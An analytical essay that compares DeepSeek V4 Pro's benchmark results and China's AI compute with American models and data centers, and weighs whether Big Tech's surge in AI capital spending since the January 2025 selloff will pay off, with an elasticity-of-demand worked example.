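DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old, while CAISI estimates that it is eight months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On familiar public tests the models are nearly tied, with V4 Pro scoring 90% on the graduate-level science test and GPT-5.5 scoring 96%. On a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI serves American interests, but its estimate is the better one because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and private tests are harder to train for.

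V4 Pro is still cheap, but American companies have closed most of the price gap at its level of ability. R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much per input token as OpenAI's model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

The US lead may have grown a little since the spring. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) put it at nine months in late November, up from three to six months, after Washington and the American laboratories acted together against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. This is one commentator's estimate, and his earlier figure is lower than CAISI's.

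### The gap in compute

The difference in compute is much larger than eight months would suggest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Cottier and Bye estimated the Chinese site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

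In theory, Colossus 2 could repeat all of V3's training in two and a half hours. No real training run would divide up so neatly, but the figure shows roughly how small DeepSeek's run was by the standards of late 2026.

China is not about to close the gap with its own chips either. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 4% of Nvidia's total compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, far fewer than Colossus 2 already has.

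Chinese AI companies are nonetheless coming to rely on Huawei, which Parekh describes as increasingly central to the options American curbs have left them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Besides using data centers in China, Chinese companies rent chips abroad, equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post. That is twelve times the capacity of Horinger.

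Amodei's trend gives a rough idea of how much such help may matter. If the cost of a given quality falls fourfold a year, a company with a fourteenth of the leader's compute should need almost two years to match the leader's model. V4 Pro was eight months behind. The calculation is crude because it compares two buildings rather than two companies' training runs, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Chinese companies have also used resources outside their own data centers, most likely rented chips and the answers of American models.

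## What AI companies spent afterwards

On 29 January 2025, two days after the selloff, the heads of Microsoft and Meta defended their AI spending plans to investors. Microsoft had set aside $80 billion for AI in its fiscal year to June, and Meta had pledged up to $65 billion. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that heavy investment would be a strategic advantage over time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company didn't have enough capacity to serve its customers, as Soni and Sophia reported in *Microsoft, Meta CEOs defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world*. But Daniel Newman, an analyst at Futurum Group, saw "too much capital expenditure, not enough consumption".

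Neither company cut its spending plans, and Amazon and Alphabet soon announced larger ones than Meta's. Based on the figures in The New York Times' *What DeepSeek?* (2025), the four companies' plans total about $320 billion, roughly $100 billion more than they had spent the year before.

### Capital spending, chip sales and electricity

The table shows how the totals for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft grew. The January 2026 forecast is an average of analysts' estimates that Reinicke reported a year after the selloff. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) collects the companies' plans for 2026 from earnings calls, but had to estimate Microsoft's first figure.

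| When | Figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | companies' plans for 2025 | about $320 billion |
| January 2026 | analysts' forecast for 2026 | about $475 billion |
| Start of 2026 | companies' plans for 2026 | more than $640 billion |
| July 2026 | companies' plans for 2026 | $720–745 billion |
| October 2026 | companies' plans for 2026 | $720–740 billion |

The slight drop in October came from Microsoft, which lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, over four-fifths of what they spent in all of 2024. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also counted as much as $88 billion from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, for a total of as much as $828 billion in 2026.

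Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. But most of the growth is in data centers, and all four companies expect to spend more in 2027.

Much of the money went to Nvidia. Its revenue was $130.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended the day before the selloff and $215.9 billion the following year. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, which would roughly equal its revenue for the entire fiscal year before the selloff.

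Those are Nvidia's own figures, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission is reportedly examining the company's accounting. Tangermann (2026) noted in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* that nobody outside the inquiry knows which issues it concerns. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and Nvidia would have to have overstated its sales enormously to hide a fall in demand since January 2025. Morrow was wrong, at least for the first two years, to suggest that Nvidia's customers might soon need fewer chips than they had thought.

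Morrow had also questioned the industry's need for electricity. But in February 2025 many of the big technology companies still said they were short of power, chips and land for new data centers, according to The New York Times. In 2026 SoftBank was developing a data center for OpenAI in Ohio that would run on a new $33 billion natural gas plant, Axios reported in *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. One project can't show how much electricity the whole industry uses, but its planners probably wouldn't propose a plant of that size if they expected efficient models to cut the need for power soon.

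### The rebound effect

Nadella's explanation that week was the rebound effect, which Kahn had also cited as a reason to doubt that Nvidia was doomed. Nadella told analysts to expect "exponentially more demand" as AI became more efficient. A week later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that when technology gets cheaper, customers think of new things to build and "usually end up spending a lot more in total".

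Nadella's claim is the safer of the two. People nearly always use more of something when its price falls, but they spend more on it only if their use grows faster than the price drops. Economists describe the response with a number called the price elasticity of demand, or *e*:

use = *k* × price^(−*e*)

spending = price × use = *k* × price^(1−*e*)

Here *k* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the models are. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens a month at $1 per million, and so pays $100 a month. The price then falls by 90%, to 10 cents per million.

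| *e* | Tokens bought after the price cut | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | about 2 billion | about $200 |
| 1 | 1 billion | $100 |
| 0.7 | about 500 million | about $50 |

The company uses at least five times as much AI in every case, but it spends more only when *e* is above 1. The same threshold applies to its demand for chips. If the price fell because each token now takes a tenth of the compute, the company's total use of compute doubles when *e* is 1.3 and halves when it is 0.7. Greater use of AI was therefore not enough to reassure Nvidia's shareholders, who needed *e* to be above 1 or *k* to grow.

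The spending since 2025 does not prove that *e* is above 1, because *k* grew too. The models of late 2026 can do a great deal that R1 could not, and customers would have wanted more of them even at an unchanged price. With *e* at 0.7, *k* would only have to double to cancel out the effect of a 90% price cut. Capital spending is also a poor measure of customer demand, because companies build data centers for the demand they expect.

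Some evidence suggests that customers' budgets have limits. Wright (2026), in *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, described businesses that had urged their staff to use as much AI as possible and were now cutting back. The consulting firm Accenture, for example, reportedly told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Claude. For an employee who always reaches the cap, *e* is exactly 1, because a lower price buys more tokens but leaves the bill at $29. One firm's policy is not enough to estimate an entire market, but this one doesn't look like the boundless demand that Jassy described.

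Demand for compute also held up because R1 was a reasoning model, which uses compute for every token of working it writes before it answers. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working and then a 500-token answer produces 21 times as many tokens as one that gives the same answer straight away. Even if the cost per token falls by 90%, the answer with working costs about twice as much as the direct answer did before the cut.

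Nvidia made a version of this point on the day of the selloff, as Nolan reported in *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*. Nvidia called R1 a perfect example of "test-time scaling", which means getting better answers by doing more computing while the model is in use, and added that running models this way takes large numbers of its chips. Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, but its customers described a similar change. Zuckerberg told Meta's employees that a growing part of the company's computing was going into running models for its users. DeepSeek had shown how to save on training, which was becoming a smaller share of the cost.

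### Whether the spending will pay

Spending rose after DeepSeek, so anyone who expected it to fall was wrong. But Luria had predicted that data centers on this scale would not earn back their cost for Nvidia's customers. Higher spending can't refute that, because if he is right, the companies have put more money into a bad investment.

Nvidia's profits don't refute it either, although optimists often cite them. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of what it sells. That is very profitable for Nvidia, but its customers pay that margin, and they still have to make money from the chips.

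The longer the equipment lasts, the less the companies have to make from it each year. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. To earn 12% a year over six years, $100 billion of such equipment has to bring in about $24 billion a year after running costs, or about $33 billion a year if it lasts only four years.

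The research firm Gartner did a similar calculation for the whole industry. It estimated that owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, according to *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026). Gartner warned that owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. For comparison, Jassy said in October that Amazon's cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue in five to ten years. Even the early end of that range is 2031, after the period Gartner's estimate covers.

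The optimists do have evidence. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft made nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest fiscal year while spending heavily. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, pointed to strong results from chip suppliers such as TSMC, and noted that investors had repeatedly mistaken signs of weakness for the end of the boom before shares reached new highs. That is a fair warning against overreacting to bad news, but it is little evidence about returns, because a company can buy too many data centers whether the market is rising or falling.

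The companies also have less cash to spare than when DeepSeek released R1. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell from about $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count, and only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's result was partly due to a European fine and to inventory it was building up to sell its own chips. A company that invests ahead of its revenue will have poor cash flow for a while whether or not the investment works, so this doesn't show that Luria was right, but it does mean a bad investment would now cost the companies more.

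The companies would find it hard to stop spending now. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early 2025, executives responded to fears of overbuilding by saying they could use the capacity for other things. Nadella called Microsoft's infrastructure "pretty fungible", and Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said Google could use spare cloud capacity for its search engine. That was a reasonable answer when Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion a year, but it is less convincing with commitments of more than $1 trillion, because a search engine can use only so much computing.

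Borrowers with weaker finances are already in more trouble. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and relies heavily on debt, tumbled in October 2026 while the cost of insuring its debt surged. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that signed contracts would more than cover what it owed. Greenhaus thought investors had singled out CoreWeave as especially risky, but he expected rising interest rates to eventually stop some AI companies from borrowing. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, worried that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make credit more expensive for other businesses, and that a slump among the largest of them could spread through the economy.

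Some of the money comes from Nvidia. According to Axios, Nvidia was considering in 2026 a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data center and, separately, financing for OpenAI to buy $350 billion of Nvidia chips. The $350 billion is about 1.6 times Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue. In a deal like that, Nvidia would book a sale when OpenAI took the chips but lose money later if OpenAI couldn't pay. Investors already doubted that OpenAI could afford the more than $1 trillion of infrastructure it had promised to build.

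A supplier that finances its customers may be helping good businesses grow faster than banks would allow, and OpenAI could borrow more cheaply with Nvidia's backing. But sales that depend on the seller's own money are weak evidence of demand. These probably don't explain much of Nvidia's growth so far, since the four largest spenders paid out more than $210 billion in a single quarter, but such sales would matter much more if those four cut back.

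DeepSeek could still help prove Luria right, though not in the way investors feared in January 2025. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) argued that the spread of cheap Chinese models adds to the danger of an American AI bubble. Demand for AI can grow enormously while competition pushes prices down to the cost of running the models, leaving nothing to pay for the data centers. American companies have also cut their prices. Meta told investors in October that its Muse models are very expensive to run, but that a more than tenfold gain in efficiency over the next year would make them profitable once they had enough revenue. If its rivals make the same gain and pass the savings on to customers, Meta may see little of that profit.

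The return on this spending is still in doubt, and that doubt is more serious than in January 2025 because much more money is at stake.

### Luria and Morrow in April 2025

Luria took a firmer line two months after the selloff. In *The AI bubble may not be bursting*, a column CNN (2025) published on 1 April, he told Morrow that the big technology companies had been "investing well in excess of the demand for AI". He thought they could afford to do this in a very strong economy, but perhaps not in the weaker one that President Trump's tariffs might bring. He still expected AI to have a huge impact, though later than promised.

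This claim has held up less well than Luria's January one. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had all said that winter that they could have sold more cloud computing with more capacity. They had reason to exaggerate, but they then raised their spending year after year, which companies with idle data centers would be unlikely to do. Luria may still be right that the investment won't be profitable, but it is much harder to argue that by the spring of 2025 the companies had already built more than their customers wanted.

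Morrow mentions DeepSeek only briefly in the April column. Her list of specific worries about AI starts with DeepSeek's "upheaval in January" and ends with CoreWeave's poor stock market debut the week before. She doesn't return to the $6 million or to the idea that good models might need far fewer chips, and she neither defends nor withdraws what she wrote in January.

In January Morrow had left the doubts about returns to Luria, but in April she wrote herself that Wall Street "may have gone too hard" in funding AI, and that there had been plenty of spending without much clarity about how it would turn into revenue. This argument is better than the one about chips because it doesn't depend on DeepSeek's accounts or on how customers respond to lower prices. Her forecast was less successful. She described the AI bubble as having a "slow leak", but by the end of the following year the four largest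 spenders planned to invest more than twice as much as they had in early 2025.
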